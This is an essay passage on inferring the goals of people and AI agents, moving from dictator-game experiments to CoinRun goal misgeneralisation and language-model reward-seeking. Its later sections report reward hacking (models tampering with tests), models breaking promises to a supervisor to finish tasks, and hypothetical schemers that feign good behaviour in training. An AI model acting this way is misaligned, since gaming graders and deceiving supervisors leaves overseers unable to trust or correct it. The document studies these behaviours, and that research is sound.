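If people want only approval, they have no reason to be generous when nobody can find out. Economists have tested this with the dictator game, in which one person gets some money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger who has no say. Across many experiments, 64 per cent of dictators gave something, and the average gift was 28 per cent of the money.

The players in these games usually don't know each other's identity, but the experimenter often knows who gave what. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) therefore hid each dictator's choice from everyone else. In each session a student monitor handed out fourteen envelopes. Twelve held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held only blank slips. Each dictator opened an envelope inside a large cardboard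 box, pocketed any number of the bills, and left enough slips to keep the envelope as thick as the others. The monitor took the sealed envelopes to strangers in another room. A stranger who found only blank slips couldn't tell whether the envelope had ever held money.

Two-thirds of the 36 dictators who had money gave nothing. Only four gave three dollars or more, though one of those gave nine. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in these games comes mostly from concern about what others may think.

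In a follow-up, three of the same researchers relaxed the secrecy in steps. According to EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, they first removed the monitor and the envelopes of blank paper, then had the experimenters record each person's choice, and finally had dictators write their choice on a form and collect their money from the experimenter. Gifts rose as secrecy decreased, but most differences between procedures were not significant. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) notes that about 40 per cent of people shared even under the strictest secrecy.

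Other attempts to remove the audience have given conflicting results:

- Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, made the same change in secrecy in three common games and found no significant effect in any of them.
- *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited* describes two experiments with 290 people that used randomised response, a technique in which chance decides some of the answers, so that no single answer gives a person away. Giving fell to almost nothing, well below the level in an ordinary double-blind game.
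- Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, went further in another direction and arranged that recipients didn't even know they were in an experiment. Dictators gave as much as in a standard double-blind game.

Cherry's team found the least giving. According to *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017), 97 per cent of the team's dictators kept everything when their choices were secret, the stakes were high and they had earned the money. But secrecy can't explain all of this result, because earning the money also changes what seems fair. In the 1991 experiments, dictators who had won their role in a quiz gave less even though the experimenter could see their choices.

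Giving can also rise without any prospect of approval. In *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, Bohnet and Frey challenged the idea that social distance matters because it affects whether people expect something in return. When dictators could identify the recipients and learn a little about them, the average gift rose to 52 per cent. The recipients couldn't identify the dictators, so they couldn't think well of any particular dictator for giving.

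### Generosity with an audience

Another experiment, with 161 Princeton students, compared public and private effort. Each student could raise money for a charity by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes. The researchers assigned each student either the American Red Cross, which most students liked, or the National Rifle Association (NRA), which most did not. About half the students had to tell the others afterwards how much they had raised. Among those who earned nothing for themselves, students working for the Red Cross averaged 900 pairs of key presses in public and 517 in private. An audience made no significant difference for students working for the NRA, so the students weren't simply showing off how fast they could press.

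Some students could also earn money for themselves. This raised private effort for the Red Cross from 517 pairs to 737, but public effort didn't rise. That makes sense if students worked hard in public partly to look generous, because being paid makes the work look less generous.

How much generosity remained without an audience depends on how we measure it. Students pressed 57 per cent as many key pairs in private as in public. But the donation fell from one cent for each of the first 200 pairs to a quarter of a cent after the 400th, and lower still after the 600th. A student who stopped at 517 pairs had raised about 3.29 dollars, and going on to 900 would have added less than a dollar, so private effort raised more than three-quarters as much money. However, students also pressed more than 300 pairs in private for the NRA, perhaps because they felt they should do what they had come to do.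 If we count only the extra effort for the Red Cross over the NRA, after allowing for payment, it was 179 pairs in private and 498 in public, so only about 36 per cent remained.

Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined results from 117 papers, covering 788,164 participants. The correlation between being observable and behaving generously was 0.141, so observability accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in generosity. The correlation was higher, at 0.248, when people's behaviour could affect how others treated them later in the experiment, which suggests that people often want approval for what it brings. But it was highest, at 0.352, when the onlookers took no part in the experiment and had no obvious power to reward anyone. Bradley and colleagues had not expected this, and they suggest that people felt closely scrutinised or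 wondered what would happen if they met the onlooker again.

### Pictures of eyes

Some researchers have replaced the onlooker with a picture of eyes. The psychologist Stefanie Northover and three colleagues combined 26 experiments on how much people give (2,732 participants) and 27 on whether they give anything (19,512 participants). The pictures had no significant effect on either, Northover reports in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

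Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, objects that those meta-analyses included only studies done under certain conditions, though he accepts that the effect looks fragile in the economic games where researchers first reported it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, found a small effect of about an eighth of a standard deviation across many kinds of behaviour in 91 articles. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* reports a 35 per cent reduction in antisocial behaviour across 15 experiments.

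If posters of eyes turned out not to change people's behavior, that would hardly count against approval as a goal. A poster can't approve of anyone, so a person who wanted approval and could tell a picture from a real observer would ignore it. If the effect is real, it is better evidence of a habit of reacting to eyes than of a goal of winning approval, and the habit would count as a small mistake in pursuing that goal.

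### How much secret conduct counts

Secret generosity barely lowers the score for approval, because a dictator who leaves two dollars in the envelope loses two dollars but no approval. The gift can only add performance bits to a longer goal that includes other people's welfare, and it adds very few because "leave two dollars" is such a short rule.

Years of skilled work without an audience would add many more. Smith knew two mathematicians, Robert Simson and Matthew Stewart, who never seemed uneasy when the public ignored some of their best work. The playwright Racine, by contrast, resolved to stop writing for the stage after *Phaedra* had a cool reception. A policy could leave out some of Simson's mathematics and still win as much approval as he did, but Racine's policy would be harder to shorten in this way.

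Smith thought poets look to other people's opinions for evidence that their work is good because they can never be sure of it themselves, whereas mathematicians can prove they are right. If so, even Racine may partly have wanted to deserve approval.

It is also hard to be sure that nobody is watching. A participant in a dictator game may doubt the experimenter's promises of anonymity or believe that God is watching. With Kosoy's full measure, we could pair the goal of approval with the belief that somebody might be watching at any time. That belief might take only about 20 bits, and it alone would explain most good conduct in private, whereas the goal of fitness needed a separate false belief for each pursuit. If an AI system adopted the goal of approval without the belief, it might help its user cheat whenever it expected nobody to find out.

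Other people may have learned their standards from an audience and now apply them without one, like the child whom adults rewarded for kindness. It would be wrong to infer that their goal is approval. Smith thought that someone who had committed a terrible crime would feel remorse even if he were sure that nobody would find out and had convinced himself that there was no God. He also describes criminals who confessed to crimes that nobody would otherwise have discovered. By confessing, they gave up the good opinion of everyone they knew, a sacrifice that laboratory dictator games don't require.

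### Dissent

Principled unpopularity is useful evidence for the same reason. Suppose an engineer reports that her firm has falsified its safety tests, knowing that her colleagues will stop speaking to her. If she wanted the approval of the people around her, she would have done better to keep quiet. If she keeps acting this way for twenty years and most of the town dislikes her, a policy of agreeing with whoever is in the room would win at least as much approval as she does. That policy would still need language and manners but, like the sperm donor's policy, it could leave out much of what she does. The approval goal could then lose enough performance bits for the inference to favor a much longer goal.

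The approval hypothesis might still hold if she wants the admiration of a different audience, such as fellow campaigners or later generations. Naming another group takes few extra bits, and this explanation is probably right for some dissenters, who are admired in their own circle. But suppose she also falls out with the campaigners when they exaggerate the evidence, and with the public when it wants to punish the wrong manager. The description then needs a new audience for each quarrel, or a single audience of people who share her principles. A program would have to identify those people by spelling out the principles or by pointing to her own judgement of what deserves approval, and either way the goal would no longer be simply to be popular.

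Most people dissent far less than this. Their policies do include what they would do in a society that admired cruelty. Anyone who wanted only approval would become cruel there, but not everyone would. Still, few of us expect to live in such a society, so these cases may count for as little as an unlikely offer of an experience machine.

### If everyone wants only approval

The hypothesis that people want only social approval leads to a regress if it applies to everyone. I want your approval, so I have to find out what you approve of. If you also want only approval, you will approve of whatever wins you approval from others, who decide what to approve of in the same way.

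We can make this more precise. Let $p_i$ be the number of dollars out of ten that person $i$ thinks a dictator should give. Suppose people take this standard entirely from one another, with weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to 1 for each person:

$$p_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j.$$

The equations hold equally well if everyone's standard is zero, five or ten. The wish for approval keeps people's standards aligned but doesn't determine what the shared standard is.

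Now suppose each person also has a private opinion, $b_i$, with a weight of only 1 per cent:

$$p_i=0.01\,b_i+0.99\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j.$$

This has exactly one solution, in which every standard is a weighted average of the private opinions. If two people attend only to each other, give approval 99 per cent of the weight, and have private opinions of zero and ten dollars, their standards end up at about 4.97 and 5.03 dollars. What people approve of therefore comes entirely from their private opinions, even when those have only 1 per cent of the weight. Smith's account avoids the regress in much the same way, because he thinks we admire certain qualities in other people before we want anyone to admire us for having them.

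One person can still live for approval, because the people around them may well approve of specific things. Inferring this goal would become a problem if an AI system did so for every member of a population it served. The system could then satisfy them all by making everyone approve of everyone else, whatever they did.

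## Game-playing agents trained on a known reward

We can't look up a person's true goal to check an inference about it. With a small AI agent trained to play a game, we at least know exactly what its training rewarded, and we can create as many conflict cases as we like to see what it does.

### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game for testing how well trained agents cope with new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left, a single coin at the far right that gives the only reward, and obstacles in between that are fatal to touch.

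In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded.

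An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 shifted levels. A crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The researchers think the trained agent's small lead came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

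Langosco's team also trained agents on a mixture of levels, some with the coin in a random place. When these made up just 2 per cent of the levels, the agents missed the coin much less often in the shifted levels, and more variety reduced the misses further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent go for coins anywhere.

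Later work shows that 2 per cent is not a general rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games. One rewards a mouse for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, agents kept heading for the corner until about 10 per cent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, it was enough for 1 per cent of the levels to have the cheese away from the dish.

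They also proved that rare conflict cases may not be enough. If each level is worth at most one point, a policy that ignores the cheese in 3 per cent of levels loses at most 0.03 points on average. Training that stops within 0.03 points of the best possible average may therefore leave that policy in place. Goal inference is weaker when conflict cases are rare for much the same reason.

Their remedy is to keep choosing levels where the agent's score is furthest below the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese then trains on many more levels with the cheese out of place. The strongest version worked even when only one level in 100,000 in the original mixture was a conflict case. But it needed the best possible score for every level, and a version that estimated those scores did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game.

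Other researchers have tried giving agents human help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests CoinRun agents that can ask for help when uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues ran an algorithm on unrewarded play in the shifted levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. After a person chose between them, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

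### Three candidate goals

Suppose we apply Kosoy's measure to the original CoinRun agent with three candidate goals: reach the coin, get as far right as possible, and maximise the reward number. On the training levels, the same actions serve all three goals, so they have equal performance bits and the goal with the shortest description ranks highest.

Maximizing the reward number is a pointer goal, and its description may be very short if the number is one of the agent's inputs. In CoinRun, the agent sees only the picture on the screen, and the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent. A goal defined on pictures would have to include a way to tell from them when the reward arrives, which takes about as many bits as describing the coin. But we will assume the number is an input, since that is the harder case for the measure.

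The lengths below are invented. Each goal gets 2,000 performance bits on the training levels. On the shifted levels, a 400-bit policy can collect coins as well as the agent does, but getting to the right as well as the agent does still takes a 2,000-bit policy.

| Candidate goal | Length in bits | Score on training levels | Score on shifted levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximise the reward number | 30 | 1,970 | 370 |
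| Get as far right as possible | 100 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Reach the coin | 300 | 1,700 | 100 |

On the training levels, the measure picks the reward number as the goal, which is the kind of mistake the objection predicts. The shifted levels correct this because the coin still gives the reward there, so when the agent runs past it, that counts against both the coin and the reward number. The crude policy's 55.50 per cent supports the assumption that it is easy to collect coins as well as the agent does.

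The inference doesn't always pick the shortest candidate goal. In an online write-up of the experiment, Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe "move right" as a simple proxy in terms of the agent's actions. Taken literally, as "press right as often as possible", this goal would be very short, but it gets almost no performance bits because a policy that only presses right would achieve it as well as the agent does. "Get as far right as possible" does better because surviving the trip takes skill.

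The goal "reach the wall at the end" also fits the behaviour described so far. To test it, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no clear difference. Inferring the goal from the critic would therefore give a different result from inferring it from the agent's actions.

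Kosoy's full measure could also pair the goal of getting the coin with a mistaken belief, such as that only coins at the right-hand end are real. This would explain why the agent runs past the others. But the belief makes the description longer, and it would also have to explain why the agent carries on through the wall. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours the more natural reading here.

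The result still depends on the beliefs we use to judge the agent. If those beliefs include the coin always being at the right-hand end, the shifted levels don't affect the inference, and it again selects the reward number. Abel and colleagues note that behaviour doesn't determine an agent's reward unless someone can intervene. Moving the coin is such an intervention, and it was easy to think of because the researchers who moved the coin already suspected which two goals the agent might have confused.

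### When the unintended goal is the true one

The designers wanted the agent to collect coins, so "get as far right as possible" is an unintended goal, but it describes the agent's behaviour well. If goal inference produces this description, the inference has succeeded and the training has failed. Inferring that the agent's goal is to collect coins would be wrong, even though the designers hoped for that result, because the agent's behaviour in the conflict cases contradicts it. A developer who got that answer might release the agent without realising anything was wrong.

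Correctly inferring an agent's goal may not be enough for value learning. If an AI system set out to help the CoinRun agent and correctly inferred that the agent's goal was to get to the right, the system would help the agent run past even more coins.

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with humans, who evolved under selection for genetic fitness but tend to care more about things like food and love. Fitness corresponds to the coin. If the comparison holds, it would be wrong to infer that people have fitness as a goal, but it could be correct to infer that they love rich food, even if they wish they didn't.

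The description "get as far right as possible" may be only approximately true. Even agents that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed it slightly less often than Langosco's team calculated for a policy that couldn't see the coin, so they may have been weakly attracted to coins.

In another of the team's games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. "Collect keys" is an unintended goal that mostly describes this behavior, though the agent did open some chests.

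It may also be unclear which policy belongs to the agent. Networks like these give each action a probability, and a researcher can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examines ProcGen, a set of games that includes CoinRun. On new levels, one network scored 5.1 times as much as random play when its actions were sampled, but less than random play when it always took the most probable action. Goal inference could give two different correct answers about that network, one for each policy.

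### Measures tested on known rewards

Several researchers have tried to measure goals in agents whose reward they knew. MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better than chance we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a particular utility function. Their model allows for mistakes but gives lower probability to those that lose more utility.

They tested this measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. The researchers widened the goal from one square to four and calculated an optimal policy for each version. They then compared the score of the true reward with that of the best utility function a neural network could find:

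| Squares in the goal | Score of the true reward | Score of the best function found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

(In the first row the search evidently missed the true reward, which would have scored higher.)

When the agent's actual goal was wider, the method preferred a narrower one. An optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts its route just as well. Fewer policies do well at the narrower goal, so doing well at it is stronger evidence that the agent has that goal. But if we put the agent next to one of the other goal squares, it would presumably step onto it. The narrower goal therefore doesn't describe the agent's whole policy, although it fits the route the agent normally takes.

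A second experiment gave an even larger discrepancy. For an agent that acted optimally except for a random action one time in ten, the true reward scored 2.4, while the best function found scored 26.1. This is probably because the agent is as prone to disastrous mistakes as to harmless ones, whereas the model assumes that an agent trying to avoid the cliff makes disastrous mistakes less often.

MacDermott and colleagues used no simplicity penalty, so a preference for simplicity can't have caused either error. They ruled out contrived goals by not letting the utility function refer to the agent's own actions, and mentioned a complexity penalty as an alternative. Such a penalty might well have corrected the second error. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 equals about 34 bits if the scores use natural logarithms, as the researchers' examples do. A function stored in a network with 256 hidden units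 probably takes far more than 34 extra bits to describe, unless some much shorter function does nearly as well. The penalty would help less with the first error, because naming two squares takes no more bits than naming four.

They prove that if an agent can affect one thing only by way of another, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer thing as towards the more distant one. A CoinRun agent can change the reward number only by touching the coin, so on their measure it can never appear more goal-directed towards the number than towards the coin. If the two tie, Kosoy's rule could still pick the number because it is shorter.

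The clearest use of a simplicity penalty is in an earlier measure from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a system is to be an agent pursuing a goal rather than a device that maps inputs to outputs. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the penalty is a Solomonoff prior over utility functions. Langosco's team later applied the method to artificial routes through a 20-by-20 grid, but gave every goal the same prior probability. They found that a route to the goal's old location almost certainly came from an agent, while aimless wandering had only a 7 per cent chance of coming from one. They didn't publish which goal was most probable under the method.

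*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) considers how sparse a reward function is, meaning roughly how few situations it rewards. Sparsity is related to simplicity but differs from it, since a reward for three arbitrary squares is sparse but may take many bits to describe. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model a goal and measures how fully the model uses its abilities to pursue it, so the evaluation cannot infer a wrong goal.

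*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says that behaviour identifies a goal only under strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and that the observer can design the agent's environments. It therefore also looks for information about goals inside the model. No one seems to have published a test of Kosoy's rule on a trained agent like the one in CoinRun.

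### What training history adds

An agent's most recent reward can also be a poor guide to its goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in a maze to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. They then trained many of the agents again with a different object. To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, the researchers had them choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs.

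The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs that hadn't been used to set the scores. But agents often remained attracted to the first object's features after the second round of training, even if the new object didn't have them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could considerably change an agent's final preferences.

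Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco's team had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. "Reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" are about equally short, so description length couldn't have predicted either result.

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. However, the effects of that history also show in what the agent does now, so a rule that considers only the present policy could still find them. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that history matters in a stronger sense, because two systems with exactly the same policy can differ in whether they have goals at all.

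On this view, a system is an agent if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to. Reinforcement learning works this way, because it can strengthen an action that earns no reward itself but makes a later one possible. An agent keeps its goals even if its developers stop further learning, because its actions still result from what it learned earlier.

Suppose we train a second network to copy the CoinRun agent by showing it many screens and the action the agent took on each. If the copy is perfect, it runs past the same coins and jumps against the same walls. Kosoy's measure would give both networks the same score and goal. On Butlin's account, the copy has no goals, because its training only compared each output with the agent's action and did not depend on what the output led to.

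Butlin's account also seems to give the original agent a different goal. It explains a reinforcement learner's actions by how they contribute to greater reward over an episode, so an agent that runs past the coin fails by its own standard. By Kosoy's measure, the same agent succeeds at getting to the right.

These answers may not conflict. Butlin's account supplies a standard for judging whether an agent is doing well, just as a heart's function lets us say that the heart is failing. Butlin says the account isn't about having a goal in mind, or about the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. But for predicting where the CoinRun agent will go next, the goal "get as far right as possible" is much more useful.

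However, if we used Butlin's account to infer goals, we would conclude that every reinforcement learner's goal is reward, including those that run past it. With Kosoy's rule, we can at least reject the training signal as the goal when the agent's behaviour contradicts it.

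## Language models and the signal they were trained on

A CoinRun agent receives only images of a game, so it has no way to learn what a score is. A modern language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before anyone starts to reward it. It could therefore have the goal "score well with whatever is grading me", which is the kind of short pointer goal that goal inference would find if the objection is right.

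Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For a programming task, the grader may run tests. For open-ended tasks, it is often a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer.

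### Candidate goals and their lengths

Such a model might have any of these goals:

- The literal training signal, meaning the function that the grader computed during training, written out in full.
- A pointer to the grader, such as "score well with whatever is grading".
- The designers' written target, meaning the behaviour that the developers describe in their own documents.
- A bundle of learned habits, such as apologising when a user objects and editing code until the tests pass.

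AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* has a similar list, and adds goals such as knowledge and power, which help with almost anything else.

The literal signal takes far more bits to describe than a pointer to the grader. A reward model with a billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits. A program that retrained it might be shorter, but it would have to contain the training data. The pointer might take a few thousand bits. That is more than the 30 we gave the reward number in CoinRun, because a language model doesn't normally receive its score as an input, so the description has to specify what counts as grading. The inference could favor the literal signal despite its length only if the model had learned the grader's quirks in such detail that any much shorter policy would score worse.

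The two goals conflict if the developers replace the grader. A model that follows the pointer would try to produce what the new grader approves of, while a model that pursues the old function would keep producing what the old grader liked.

A written target of 50,000 words has about 300,000 characters. Good compression stores English at roughly one bit per character, so the text takes about 300,000 bits, and a program would need more to interpret words like "honest" and "harm". But a program can also point to the designers' target with "do what the developers want". This probably takes a few thousand bits too, perhaps somewhat more than the pointer to the grader, because a want is harder to define than a score. So a preference for short goals strongly favours pleasing the grader over following the document, but only slightly favours it over doing what the developers want.

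Describing the habits would take more bits than either pointer. Listing 10,000 habits at 50 bits each would take 500,000 bits, and a list that covered every response would be the contrived function.

### Turner's argument that reward isn't the goal

Reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust the network, strengthening the computations that led to high-scoring actions. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that this is no particular reason to expect a model to pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. That choice is a conflict case of the kind we have been using.

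In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button whenever an AI system puts rubbish in a bin. The system's computations at those moments are about rubbish, so the button strengthens those computations. Later, the system learns that pressing the button changes how it will act in future. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons and less rubbish would reach the bin, so pressing it is a bad plan by the standards the system has learned so far.

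Training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Turner compares it to evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness without producing people who pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red things just as much as agents that seek reward.

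Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the best policy for its reward, but they assume that it keeps trying every action. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would have to travel across the world for cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. A real system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner later limited the essay's scope to training methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions an objection by the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

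Language models raise a different problem for the argument because they have been trained on thousands of pages about reward. That is a reason to consider whether a model might start out with thoughts like "putting this away will earn reward", which reinforcement learning would then strengthen. Turner's reply to this concern is that a system could equally well start out with thoughts about the colour of the walls, and Turner sees no reason to consider either. But Turner also writes that the most direct way to become a reward optimiser is to make decisions for the sake of reward already, and leaves open what happens when a pretrained language model goes through reinforcement learning. Turner has since come to think reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, partly because of pretraining.

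### The case that training selects for score-seeking

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from selection instead. For each motive a model might have, they ask how much the resulting actions would cause training to preserve that motive. Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests are wrong, so a model motivated to write correct code loses points that a model motivated to get points would earn. Whenever the grader has flaws, a model that pursues the designers' intended goal gets less reward than it could.

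This counts against the designers' target more than it counts in favour of the pointer to the grader, because other motives can also earn full marks. A well-tuned bundle of habits can, and so can what Mallen and Shlegeris call a schemer, a model with some long-term goal, such as making paperclips, that scores well in training to gain influence afterwards. All of these motives could produce the same answers in training.

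New kinds of tasks are a reason to expect a model to learn something more general than habits. On such a task, the model may be able to predict what would score well without having a habit that produces it. Training then strengthens whatever general motive leads to the high-scoring action. How much this matters depends on how varied the training is. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one habit for each may be enough.

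Simplicity might also favour score-seeking, since one general motive could take fewer parameters than thousands of specific ones. But Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish the simplicity of a goal from the simplicity of all the weights used to pursue it, and Kosoy's rule penalises only the length of the goal. "Please the grader" is a short goal, but a model that pursues it has to work out each time what the grader wants, while a model acting on habits can skip that step. If training favours fast computation, it may therefore favour habits even when score-seeking has the shorter description.

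Developers can create a conflict case by credibly offering the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A score-seeker would accept. A model that shared the designers' target would refuse, but a schemer might refuse too, to avoid being found out.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, acknowledges that the original account left out a model's reflection, which might be the main cause of its motives. It also gives more weight to ideas that models pass to each other, which the original discussed only in an appendix.

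In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training language models on human feedback, made a version of the selection argument in three lectures in Toronto. According to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his estimate of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". This forecast doesn't depend on whether models want the score for its own sake.

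In an interview the same month, Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, though he gave no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Better graders would also affect goal inference, because the more closely a grader's scores match what the developers want, the fewer cases there are where getting a high score conflicts with doing what they want.

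### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can create conflict cases by changing a model's beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another; in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared the style of their code.

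They contrasted the grader with someone else because of a result from early trials, in which they changed only what one party preferred. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that European law supposedly required, because it had inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law. Similarly, a model that wanted to help users might adopt the grader's style because it assumed users liked that style too.

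The team tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, training one to please each of three targets: the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader used a particular construction 81 percentage points more often when the grader liked it and users didn't than in the reverse case. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

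They then tested four checkpoints saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model's style grew during training, while the balance of influence among users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This time the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives how often the model broke its promise:

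| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training.

This is good evidence for the pointer to the grader, at least on tasks like these. A model that pursued the literal training signal, or just repeated old habits, would have had little reason to change its behavior when it learned of a new preference. For the late checkpoint, the pointer to the grader would be unintended but would largely describe the model's actual goal. The result doesn't show whether the model pursued high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both.

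The trend also comes from only one training run, and an influence that nobody tested, such as OpenAI's written specification, might outweigh the grader's. Because the method changes the model's weights, each copy is a new policy under Kosoy's definition, so we have to assume that the documents changed its beliefs but not its goal.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. It is common in coding models, but it isn't enough to show what goal a model has, since a model that seeks high scores, a schemer, and a model with a habit of making tests pass might all do it.

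Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. Switching the grader's preference changed how often the original gpt-oss-120b used the grader's preferred construction by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the changes were 2 and 15 points. None of the invented documents mentioned cheating, so a habit of tampering with tests would not by itself explain the larger changes after training. The training had apparently produced something broader, though the effect was much weaker in Kimi.

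In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else changes when a model learns to cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can make them misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes the same pattern in separate training runs. Misaligned behaviour rose clearly at about the time a model began to cheat, and models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

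Wanting a high score doesn't explain this very well, because misbehaving elsewhere may earn nothing. It explains the effect of inoculation prompting even less well. This technique adds an instruction to the training prompts that presents the cheat as acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with such prompts still cheated, but scored about the same on misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. The same kind of cheat was rewarded with and without these prompts, yet the models generalised differently. That fits Turner's view that what reward strengthens depends on what the model was computing at the time. It also means that we can't determine a model's goal from its training signal, even if we know the signal exactly.

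The researchers also tried to get the same protection without the prompts, by training a model on documents in which reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not prevent the wider misalignment. This is a problem for any method that relies on implanted beliefs, because a model may profess a belief that has little influence on what it does. Højmark and colleagues found large changes in behaviour, so the problem probably doesn't affect their positive results much, but a model that showed no change might just have failed to use the belief.

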